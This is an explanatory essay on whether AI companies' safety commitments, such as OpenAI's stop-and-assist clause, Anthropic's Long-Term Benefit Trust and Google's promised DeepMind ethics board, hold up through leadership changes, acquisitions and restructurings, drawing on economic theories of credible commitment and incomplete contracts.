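# Whether an AI lab's safety commitments survive leadership change, acquisition and restructuring

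## What is an AI lab's safety commitment, and what can end it?

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems began by promising to put safety ahead of profit or speed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit research organisation. Some of its staff left to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a company devoted to AI safety. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 after agreeing to set up an ethics board. People still call such companies "labs", though the largest now sell products worldwide.

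A safety commitment is an AI company's stated promise to limit, delay, test or oversee its work for the sake of safety. People who rely on such a promise are often relying on the people who run the company. A researcher choosing an employer, for example, might trust a lab because she knows who runs it and what they have written about the risks. If the founders then leave, investors gain the votes to replace them, or a larger company buys the firm, the promises may still be on the website. Whether she still has reason to believe them depends on what else, besides those people, made the company keep them.

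### The argument for a safety-focused leader

Her problem bears on an argument that has shaped the industry, that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI, it is better for careful people to build it first. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety research needs an institution that has such models and also puts safety first.

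In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes a Plan C that relies on a leading company using a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, the problem of AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The lead improves safety only if someone decides to use it that way while rivals are catching up and investors would probably prefer another product. Plan C therefore assumes that a person willing to make that decision will be in charge at the time.

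*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models each developer as a single agent with a fixed degree of safety-consciousness, and examines how subsidising inputs such as computing power affects overall safety. Subsidising a developer often improves safety if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but can often do harm if it is only somewhat more so. If safety-consciousness instead means how bad a developer thinks a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried developer is better under many parameter values, because the more worried one will compromise less on safety anyway. In a real company, however, safety-consciousness can change. If backers help a lab into the lead because it is far more careful than its rivals, and a new chief executive then leaves it only a little more careful, the model implies that their help could turn out to have been a mistake.

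A lab's board, chief executive, investors, staff and suppliers want different things, and what the lab does depends on which of them has the last word that year. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, openly states the usual assumption that cautious labs face the same financial incentives as reckless ones, but that their leaders' values insulate them. If that is right, a lab loses this protection when those leaders leave. Staff also have their own incentives. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a safety researcher described trying to stay financially comfortable both with quitting and with the company's shares losing value, and conceded that some risk of distorted incentives remained.

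### The stop-and-assist clause

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

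The clause requires nothing of OpenAI until a rival pulls ahead, so its value depends entirely on what the people running OpenAI do then. They would have to judge whether the rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and whether its chance of success is better than even, and they would have the most to lose from answering yes. OpenAI can't build a track record that would reassure anyone, because there are no smaller occasions on which to keep the promise.

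OpenAI nonetheless presented the clause as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it with a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The October 2025 restructuring removed the cap, but the text of the clause remains. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who follow the restructuring, found it on OpenAI's website in September 2026. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had also required OpenAI to keep its Charter as a condition of letting the restructuring proceed. The campaign added that OpenAI has given little public sign of how it regards the obligation.

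OpenAI's leaders have since published documents that suggest they are moving away from the clause on stepping aside. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles with no such clause. In the nearest passage, he foresees periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". In June, OpenAI (2026) named those five principles as the guide to its work. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards, and wrote that from a commercial perspective "competition drives progress". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes further than the documents do, since nobody has withdrawn the clause, but it would be rash to rely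 on it.

### Who decides in a company

Company law governs who will be running OpenAI, or any other lab, at a critical moment. A board of directors oversees a company and picks its chief executive, who hires the rest of the staff. Shareholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them for breach of duty. When Anthropic announced its own governance structure, it pointed out that only shareholders have these rights, and that companies often pay directors in shares. The main ways of holding a board accountable all push it towards the shareholders' financial interests.

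Founders who want a different result have a few tools, including the public benefit corporation (PBC). This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others affected by the company, and a public purpose stated in its charter, or certificate of incorporation. (OpenAI's Charter, which contains the stop-and-assist clause, is a statement of principles rather than this legal document.) The PBC form lets directors consider more than shareholders' interests, but it doesn't change who can dismiss them, and only a small group of people can sue a PBC over its purpose. Anthropic, itself a PBC, judged the form insufficient on its own because it leaves directors accountable only to shareholders.

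Another tool is to issue shares with unequal rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public, lists five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, including the public | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
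| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the remaining directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |

Classes T, F and E carry no right to profits, so control here is separate from financial interest. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people.

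OpenAI uses a nonprofit parent instead. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to the mission. It holds a special class of stock in the for-profit PBC that gives it the sole power to appoint that company's directors. (OpenAI calls this stock Class N; Anthropic uses the same letter for non-voting shares.) The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviews safety decisions and can delay or stop a model's release. On paper the parent's power is nearly complete, but the two boards have almost the same members. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of OpenAI, counts two of the Foundation's eleven directors who do not also sit on the company's board. The more recent of the two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026.

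The Trust and the Foundation are both mission guardians, which are bodies that can override investors for the sake of the mission and whose members the investors do not choose.

### What holds a commitment up

The most useful thing to know about a commitment is who would have to agree, or merely look away, before it could lapse.

| What holds it up | Example | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A public statement | Promises that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 | Management, at any time |
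| An internal policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Management or the board |
| A team with staff and money | A safety research group with its own computing budget | Whoever sets the budget |
| A contract | The SSC's right of approval over safety matters | The parties, by changing it or not enforcing it |
| A purpose in the legal charter | Anthropic's "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" | Directors who read it loosely, or those with the votes to amend it |
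| A body with power over the board | The LTBT, the OpenAI Foundation | The body itself, by not acting, or whoever can change its powers |
| A law | SB 53, California's AI safety law | Legislators, or officials who do not enforce it |

Public statements have a poor record as safety commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments and credited only five of the companies with reporting safety evaluations. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rated the labs' voluntary commitments as failing on accountability because companies revise them unilaterally. When one lab weakens its standards, competition gives its rivals a reason to weaken theirs.

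A safety commitment backed by law can require less than a company's voluntary policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, calls for the company to stop further development of a model that reaches "critical" capability in certain fields. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules, and the company can be penalized for breaking it. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that the newer document omits the duty to stop and largely covers models in outside use, while the older one also covers models that OpenAI runs internally. Governments can also withdraw their requirements. In January 2025 an executive order revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements.

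A commitment can also move down the table while its wording stays the same. The stop-and-assist clause began as a public statement, and an agreement with two attorneys general now covers the document that contains it.

### Events and endings

A founder may leave or be dismissed by the board, but neither event usually changes who holds the votes. Anthropic is an exception on Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, under which the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. In a sale, the buyer gets the shares and with them the power to appoint directors. In a merger, staff who joined a careful company may end up under a board that made no safety commitments. A sale or merger is a change of control, meaning a shift in who can appoint the directors or otherwise decide what the company does. An acqui-hire avoids a change of control because the larger company hires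 a start-up's leaders and staff, often with a licence to its technology, but doesn't buy the start-up itself.

A conversion changes a company's legal form, as OpenAI's did in 2025. A stock market listing lets the public buy shares. Anthropic listed in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A listing need not shift control, and the Class F share is meant to prevent that in Anthropic's case, but a listing does bring in owners with no tie to the founding promises. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* predicts that a listing of OpenAI, if it happens, will increase the pressure to make money for shareholders.

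Leadership changes, acquisitions and restructurings rarely end a safety commitment by themselves. They change who can end it, and the commitment may not end until years later. It may also end without any of these events.

The plainest way for a safety commitment to end is for somebody to revoke it. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company had removed the word "safely" from its mission. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) traced the removal to the 2024 version, which reduced several sentences to one. When a commitment is revoked, readers can at least compare the old and new texts.

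A lab can weaken a safety commitment by reinterpreting it. On "safety and security" issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, but the company has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security issues. A later board could narrow this duty considerably by treating an awkward question as commercial.

A lab can also leave a commitment's wording and meaning unchanged but provide too little staff or money to carry it out. The members of the SSC are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any dedicated staff to help them oversee the company, though the Foundation had hired several people to make grants.

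Finally, a commitment may remain with a company that no longer does the work it covers. Inflection was one of the companies that made the White House promises. Microsoft then hired Inflection's leaders and most of its staff, but a promise by Inflection does not bind Microsoft.

### What would count as survival

In the cases that follow, a commitment has survived an event if the people who do the work afterwards still keep it when that means giving something up, and interpret it in a way its makers would recognise. A web page that is still online or a committee that still meets is poor evidence of survival.

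Many commitments have never yet required a lab to sacrifice anything, so they are untested. An untested commitment deserves more confidence if someone who would not profit from a breach has the power to prevent one, and enough staff and information to see it coming. The stop-and-assist clause is untested and has little of this protection. The SSC deserves more confidence. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had met no pushback. This is the right kind of evidence, but outsiders can't tell how much the lab sacrificed without knowing the reasons for the delays or how long they lasted.

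The standard should let labs change their commitments as they learn. Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and calls the worry misplaced. Anthropic let large enough majorities of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, because a new structure is rarely right the first time. A commitment can therefore change and still survive if the people who change it publicly give a reason related to the danger, such as that it has proved smaller or that a better safeguard now exists. If they change it because competitors were moving faster, the commitment has failed, since it was meant to hold in that situation.

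Altman has promised openness about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change. His five principles leave out the stop-and-assist clause, and the silence about it is already hard to reconcile with that promise. He should explain publicly if the clause no longer guides the company, and the omission is strange if it still does.

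## Why might a sincere promise fail?

Even if OpenAI's leaders fully meant the stop-and-assist clause when they published it in 2018, they could still refuse to stop when a rival pulled ahead, without caring any less about safety. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best promise to make now can stop being the best choice when it is time to keep it.

### When the promise has done its work

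*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. A government would rather nobody built there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams or levees. But people can see that once the houses exist, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood, so they build anyway and the government then builds the levees. Patents pose the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it.

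In the two-period version of their model, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and all four affect social welfare, S. People choose x₁ partly by predicting π₂. By the second period x₁ is fixed, so a government doing its best from there satisfies

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could bind itself at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

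(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term measures how the expected policy changes what people do beforehand, such as not building on the flood plain. The later government ignores the term because its choice can no longer affect what people have already done (x₁).

Nobody in this model is short-sighted, and the government's goals never change. Putting better people in charge therefore doesn't solve the problem unless those people value promise-keeping in itself, in which case the promise is safe for as long as they stay.

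Suppose a lab promises at its founding to hold back any model it can't show to be safe. Because of the promise, researchers accept lower pay, donors give money, and legislators decide they can leave the matter to the industry. Six years later the lab has a model it can't show to be safe, and a rival is about to release a similar one. The lab has spent the donations, and the legislators have turned to other issues. If the lab held the model back, it would lose revenue and perhaps its lead, and it would regain few of those early benefits.

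The comparison with the flood plain is a little unfair to the lab, because researchers can resign if it breaks its word, and a lab that cares about safety has its own reasons to avoid a dangerous release. But many of its leaders joined to keep careful people in front, so they will easily accept staying in front as a reason to go ahead with a risky release.

### Why a good name is not enough

Fear of ruining its reputation may not be enough to make a lab keep a promise. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), the classic historical study of credible commitment, examines how English kings borrowed money in the seventeenth century. North and Weingast argue that a ruler can make a promise credible either by building a record of keeping promises or by accepting rules that prevent him from breaking them. Rulers very seldom made their promises credible by their record alone.

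In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. A year later he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, which his lenders did not get back until 1628. A king's reputation protects lenders only while he values future loans more than what he would gain by defaulting. Future loans counted for little in a war that threatened his throne. A king could also default because he had found somebody richer to borrow from, as Edward I did when he confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

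After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and Parliament represented the people with money to lend. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will or live on income that Parliament did not control. The country had dethroned two kings within forty years, so the threat to remove another was believable. Parliament also agreed to raise enough tax, which removed much of the Crown's motive to default.

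Government debt then grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the 1730s. Lenders were lending far more at lower rates, so they presumably thought the risk had fallen. The change was more gradual than it looks from these figures, because the later Stuart kings had already improved the Crown's finances, though they too defaulted on part of their debt in 1672.

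If the leaders of a lab in a race think the next model will decide whether the company survives, they will care little about its reputation in ten years, much like a king at war. A lab that starts on donations needs its donors' trust only until it finds investors with far more money, just as a borrower needs a lender's trust only until a richer lender comes along.

The English remedy is harder to copy. Parliament protected lenders because it represented them. A lab's safety promise mostly protects the general public, who hold few of its shares and don't elect its directors. A mission guardian has to act for the public, usually without the personal stake that kept Parliament watchful. Lenders could also charge a king higher interest when they distrusted him, but the public has no similar rate to watch for signs that a lab's promise has become less believable.

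### Who decides what nobody wrote down

A lab is unlikely to be able to write its promise in such detail that no later leader could get around it. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) explains that real contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things because nobody can foresee every event. Somebody then has to decide what to do about the omissions. Hart calls the right to decide residual control, and argues that owning something means having this right over it. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If the book sells well and the contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to do one.

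Hart's example of private prisons is closer to AI safety. Governments' contracts with American prison companies cover food, hygiene and health care in detail, but leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of staff. A company can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards without breaking its contract, and Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent. A lab's promise might likewise list the tests that a model must pass before release, but leave whoever has residual control to decide how long the testers get and whether the rule covers a model that only the lab's own staff use.

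Outside investors often want that control. Imagine founders who need a billion dollars and have little money of their own. They can offer investors a share of the profits, but no agreement can list every decision that might reduce those profits, and the investors know the founders care about other things. So the investors ask for votes, board seats or vetoes.

Hart describes a model of this bargain between a manager, who gets personal satisfaction from pursuing a vision for the company, and an investor, who wants only money. If the manager keeps all the control, the investor may expect too little return to invest. If the investor has all the control, he may chase profit so ruthlessly that he destroys what the manager cared about, and the manager can't afford to pay him to stop. Under some assumptions, the best compromise gives the manager control when the company does well and the investor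 control when it does badly. Kaplan and Strömberg, whose study of start-up deals Hart cites, found that venture capital contracts often work this way. For instance, an investor might gain control of the board if earnings fall below a set level.

Investment terms can leave founders in control while the company has plenty of money and can easily afford to be cautious, then remove that control when one delayed release could put it out of business. This is close to the worst arrangement for a safety commitment. A lab with many willing investors can refuse such terms, but it may have to accept them after a bad year.

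A company that buys a lab may promise not to intervene in its safety decisions. Grossman and Hart argue that an owner cannot bind itself to intervene only in some matters, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify in advance.

Hart himself has doubts about the theory's foundations. Other economists have shown that fully rational parties could fill the gaps with elaborate procedures, which would make ownership matter much less. He knows of nobody who has used these procedures, and concludes that people who write contracts are not fully rational. A lab's promises will have gaps even if economists disagree about why contracts have them.

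### Pressure from people without votes

An owner controls a company's assets but can't stop its staff from leaving. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) extended the theory to companies with many workers and concluded that indispensable people should own the assets. If somebody else owns them, an indispensable worker can still win large concessions by threatening to leave.

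*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders but gave large profit interests to their staff and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. These groups have more leverage than ordinary shareholders because a lab can't operate without them. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. A supplier in that position can influence safety decisions even if it has no vote.

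The phrase "amoral drift" comes from *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017), which explains how a company can lose its principles in a sale even if most of its shareholders share them. Suppose a clean company earns $100 and could earn $150 by causing $60 of pollution damage. Shareholders who count a dollar of damage as worse than about 83 cents of lost profit would vote to stay clean. A bidder then offers $120 for the company and warns that anyone who holds out will get less. Each small shareholder reasons that one decision won't change the outcome, and sells. Nobody has a matching incentive to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because they would pay $150 for a company that would then be worth $100.

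Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American law now makes this kind of bid difficult, but they think some drift may continue because many directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value.

Competition can make a promise easier or harder to keep. Hart and Zingales show that when dirty rivals push prices down far enough, a company gives up less profit by staying clean, because there is less profit to be had. But it may then have to close if it stays clean. And if there are only two companies, customers may go to the dirty one, which does the damage anyway. The leading labs are closer to the two-company case. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, expect companies without mission guardians to rush into any profitable business that a company with guardians gives up.

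A commitment also depends on staff who notice when a plan would break it and are willing to object. They are the people most likely to resign after a breach, which leaves fewer people to object to the next one. Fried and Reiter report that the researchers best known for caution eventually left OpenAI after its 2023 crisis and started competing companies.

Leaders can also change their minds. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, OpenAI's founders gave up its purely nonprofit form once they decided that they couldn't compete without far more capital. Labs sometimes revise their safety policies under the same leaders, too. Outsiders struggle to judge these changes, because a leader who has learned that a danger was exaggerated will give much the same explanation as one who is tired of the sacrifices that caution requires.

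### Leaving room to change

A promise that nobody can change is also dangerous. Suppose a lab commits to withholding any model that fails a particular test, then learns that the test measures the wrong thing. If it can't change the rule, it will withhold harmless models that fail the test and release dangerous ones that pass.

Hart and Zingales doubt that a founder could write the right decision into a company's charter in advance, and suspect that courts might not uphold a charter that could never be changed. A founder could instead appoint a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors. They think this works well in charitable foundations, but that in a business it can also make incompetent managers impossible to remove.

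Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians may harm both the investors and the mission by doing too much. Critics usually worry instead that guardians will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter count three companies that have given guardians this kind of power over investors, and say that guardians at two of them brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Three companies are too few to show how common the problem is, but it is a real one. Fried and Reiter suggest that the shareholders' power over Anthropic's Trust, which they call a "kill switch", is a remedy, but accept that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

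A kill switch of this kind lets the people who would profit most from relaxing a commitment change it. Under the English settlement, by contrast, the Crown could still change the terms of its loans in an emergency, but only if the lenders' representatives agreed. A lab that wants its promises to be flexible and credible should let them change only with the approval of somebody who gains nothing from the change and knows enough to judge the reasons for it.

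### How small risks add up

These risks could accumulate over time. If a commitment has the same chance p of ending each year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − p)ᵗ. The rates below are only illustrative.

| Assumption | Chance that the commitment is in force after ten years |
|---|---|
| A 5% chance of losing it each year | 60% |
| A 10% chance each year | 35% |
| Two independent routes to losing it, each with a 5% chance a year | 36% |
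| Two 5% routes that always occur together | 60% |
| A yearly chance that climbs steadily from 0.5% to 9.5% | 60% |
| A 5% chance of loss each year, and a 20% chance each year of restoring a lost commitment | 81% |

Even a 5% annual risk of failure ends about two in five commitments within a decade. Adding a second, independent 5% risk is almost as bad as doubling the first to 10%. A commitment could fail because of investor control, dependence on suppliers, staff departures, competition or a change of mind. If each of these had an independent 5% chance a year of ending a commitment, only about 8% of commitments would last ten years.

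That figure is probably too pessimistic, because the routes are correlated. A funding crisis can give investors control, drive out staff and make rivals more threatening at the same time. If two risks always occur together, the second does no extra harm, and the chance of survival goes back up to 60%. Correlation between labs, however, makes it less likely that at least one of several careful labs will keep its word, since a single race could break all their promises in the same year.

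The yearly risk that a commitment fails probably also rises with the stakes. Rulers have long defaulted on their debts under the strain of major wars. At the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, according to Fried and Reiter, the guardians and the company's owner settled their disputes in private for about two decades before the arrangement broke down. If the risk climbs by one percentage point a year from 0.5% to 9.5%, it still averages 5%, and about 60% of commitments still last ten years. But 88% survive the first five years, and only 68% of those survive the next five. A lab's good early record would then be a poor guide to what it will do once its models are powerful enough for the promise to matter.

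Finally, a lab may restore a commitment that it has lost, much as English governments won back lenders' trust after the default of 1672. With a one-in-five chance of restoration each year, the commitment is in force after ten years 81% of the time. But the lab may restore it too late to recall copies of a dangerous model that it has meanwhile published for anyone to download.

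## What became of the ethics board Google promised DeepMind?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. They foresaw that a buyer might not share their caution, so when Google bought the company in January 2014, they made it agree to an ethics and safety board that would guard against misuse of the technology. Google has never published the board's membership or rules, so much of what is known about it comes from anonymous insiders and one author's interviews. The documents Google has published mostly concern what came afterwards.

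### The condition of the sale

Google didn't mention the board when it announced the purchase. The public learned of it from a leak to The Information, a technology news site, and senior DeepMind staff later confirmed that it existed, The Guardian reported in January 2017.

Outsiders did not know what the board was for. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked whether the founders wanted it as an ordinary precaution or as a last attempt to save humanity from extinction. Google had bought seven robotics companies the previous December, one of which had American military contracts, and people were speculating about robot armies. Lin and Selinger pointed out that Google might simply want a better search engine. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that the terms of the sale also barred any use of DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence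 purposes.

The Economist's magazine 1843 published a fuller account in 2019. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, a person familiar with the transaction said that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement would stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. The magazine also reported that an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind ever built.

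A board with that power would be one of the strongest mission guardians any AI company has had, because it could deny Google control of the technology it had paid for. But the board would have had little to do until somebody built AGI, and until then Google, as DeepMind's owner, held residual control over its budget, computers and products. Somebody would also have had to decide that a particular system was AGI, and neither company has said publicly who that would be. Futurism noted that some of the magazine's anonymous sources doubted DeepMind would ever build AGI. If Google's negotiators had the same doubts, they would have seen little risk in giving up control over it.

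### One meeting, then silence

The board's only meeting with a known date was in August 2015 and went badly, according to an excerpt in Colossus magazine from *The Infinity Machine*, the 2026 book for which Sebastian Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length. It took place at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale. Four months later, Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI as a rival to Google. The outsiders who knew enough about AI to oversee DeepMind were often the people best placed to compete with it, so Google had an obvious reason not to show them its plans again.

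The public knew none of this. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google several times about the board and got one answer on the record, in January 2016. DeepMind would not name the members, describe their discussions or publicly confirm that they had officially met. In October 2017 it launched a unit to study AI's effects on society, and Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) distinguished this unit from the promised board, whose members were still unknown. According to the article, the board convened in early 2016, some months after the meeting Mallaby describes. That may just be when DeepMind began to talk about the board.

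Secrecy made the promise easier to abandon, because outsiders who don't know who sits on a board can't notice when its members stop meeting. DeepMind probably had very little to disclose, but for several years people who asked about the board could take the company's silence for discretion.

### Project Mario

DeepMind's leaders then tried to negotiate something stronger in talks that Mallaby calls Project Mario. One proposal was a nine-member board with three members from DeepMind, three independent members, and three from Alphabet, the holding company that became Google's parent in 2015. DeepMind and Alphabet would each have needed two of the three independents to reach a majority of five without the other, so who picked the independents would have mattered a great deal. The board could have outvoted Alphabet from its first meeting, so Alphabet would have been giving up far more than control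 of a technology that might never exist.

The founders also wanted to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", which would serve the world as well as Alphabet's shareholders. British law has no such form. It does have the similarly named community interest company, for businesses with a public purpose, but nobody had used anything like it to run a laboratory that spent hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

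The founders planned to leave with outside funding if Alphabet refused. This was a serious threat, since Google had bought DeepMind largely for its researchers and could not stop them from resigning. Hart and Moore's theory of ownership predicts that indispensable workers can win concessions by threatening to leave. But Alphabet would have kept DeepMind's code and patents, and the researchers would have needed another rich backer to pay for their computers. That backer would probably have wanted some control in return.

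The two sides negotiated over a draft agreement, which was heavily marked up by 2017, but they never completed it. The delay probably suited Alphabet, because DeepMind depended more on the company each year. In its 2019 accounts, DeepMind reported a loss of £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off about £1.1 billion that the lab owed it.

### The health unit moves to Google

During the talks, Google took over a part of DeepMind that had made its own promises to the public. DeepMind had worked with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, on Streams, an app that warns doctors and nurses when a patient may have acute kidney injury. The hospitals gave DeepMind records on about 1.6 million patients. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law, partly because it had not told patients enough about how it was using their data.

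To reassure people who worried about Google's ownership, DeepMind promised never to link patient data to Google accounts, products or services, and it appointed a panel of outside reviewers who published annual reports. In November 2018 it announced that the Streams team would join Google's new health division and that the panel would close. Google completed the transfer in September 2019.

Critics called this a betrayal. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and that no contract would move to Google without their consent. Google could keep the promise as DeepMind had worded it by running Streams without connecting anyone's medical records to a Gmail account. But patients had also been relying on a separate company between their records and Google, and on named outsiders who inspected that company, and the transfer removed both.

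The reviewers had much of what the ethics board lacked, including published names and regular reports. Their role still ended with the reorganisation, because they had no say in it.

### Google's week-long council and the end of the talks

In 2019, Google announced its own AI ethics council of eight external members, who were to meet four times that year and consider questions such as military uses of AI and its value to authoritarian governments. Google cancelled the council just over a week later, amid controversy over several of the members (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). People could object to the members because Google had published their names, whereas DeepMind's board had avoided a similar dispute by staying secret. Neither approach produced a working board, though the public at least knew that the 2019 council had been cancelled.

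In April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the effort to negotiate a more autonomous structure was over, according to unnamed people cited in Fudzilla (2021). He added that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Google confirmed that Suleyman, who had moved there from DeepMind and would later lead Inflection before joining Microsoft, sat on the board. DeepMind confirmed that Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, would join him.

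DeepMind therefore had a voice in the reviews. But the council examined new projects and products for all of Google, and Google chose its members. It could give good advice and might well have stopped a bad product, but it wasn't a guardian of DeepMind's mission, and it wasn't independent of Google, the owner DeepMind's founders had wanted to restrain.

### The merger with Google Brain

Google later stopped running DeepMind as a separate lab. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI research group, and made Hassabis chief executive of the combined Google DeepMind. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, told employees in *Google DeepMind* that the changes would speed up Google's progress in AI and help it develop more capable systems more safely. A year later, Google moved more of its model-building and responsible-AI staff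 into the unit, in a reorganisation that Pichai presented in *Building for our AI future* as a way to improve "velocity and execution".

The merger gave Hassabis many more people and much more responsibility, but it also made the reported 2014 agreement harder to apply. A rule about AGI built by DeepMind made sense while DeepMind was a separate laboratory. Gemini, Google's main family of models, comes from a unit that combines DeepMind's staff and methods with Google's own. If a future Gemini model amounted to AGI, Google could argue that it was never the DeepMind technology that the agreement covered. An owner can therefore make this kind of contract ineffective by reorganising the company, even if the text stays the same.

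### What changed in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) described the new arrangement in messages to staff, published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Nobody took over the title of chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He oversees the development of Gemini, research on frontier AI, and the teams behind the Gemini app and its developer tools.

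Hassabis wrote that he had decided to hand over daily operations so he could "focus on the big picture". He would continue to advise Kavukcuoglu and the unit's other leaders. Neither he nor Pichai mentioned the chair or any board having the power to block a release.

This was a change of leadership, not of control, since Google owned DeepMind throughout. Some of the shift had already happened. In June 2025, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect and a senior vice president reporting directly to him. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) described the August announcement as formalising Hassabis's move away from daily management.

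Staff disagreed about what the change meant. For *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three DeepMind engineers, who asked for anonymity. They said power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step" in a continuing trend. Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, which fits the 2025 appointment.

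A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to Mountain View. The spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Google did not attribute the change to its delayed models, though Gemini 3.5 Pro was then months behind schedule.

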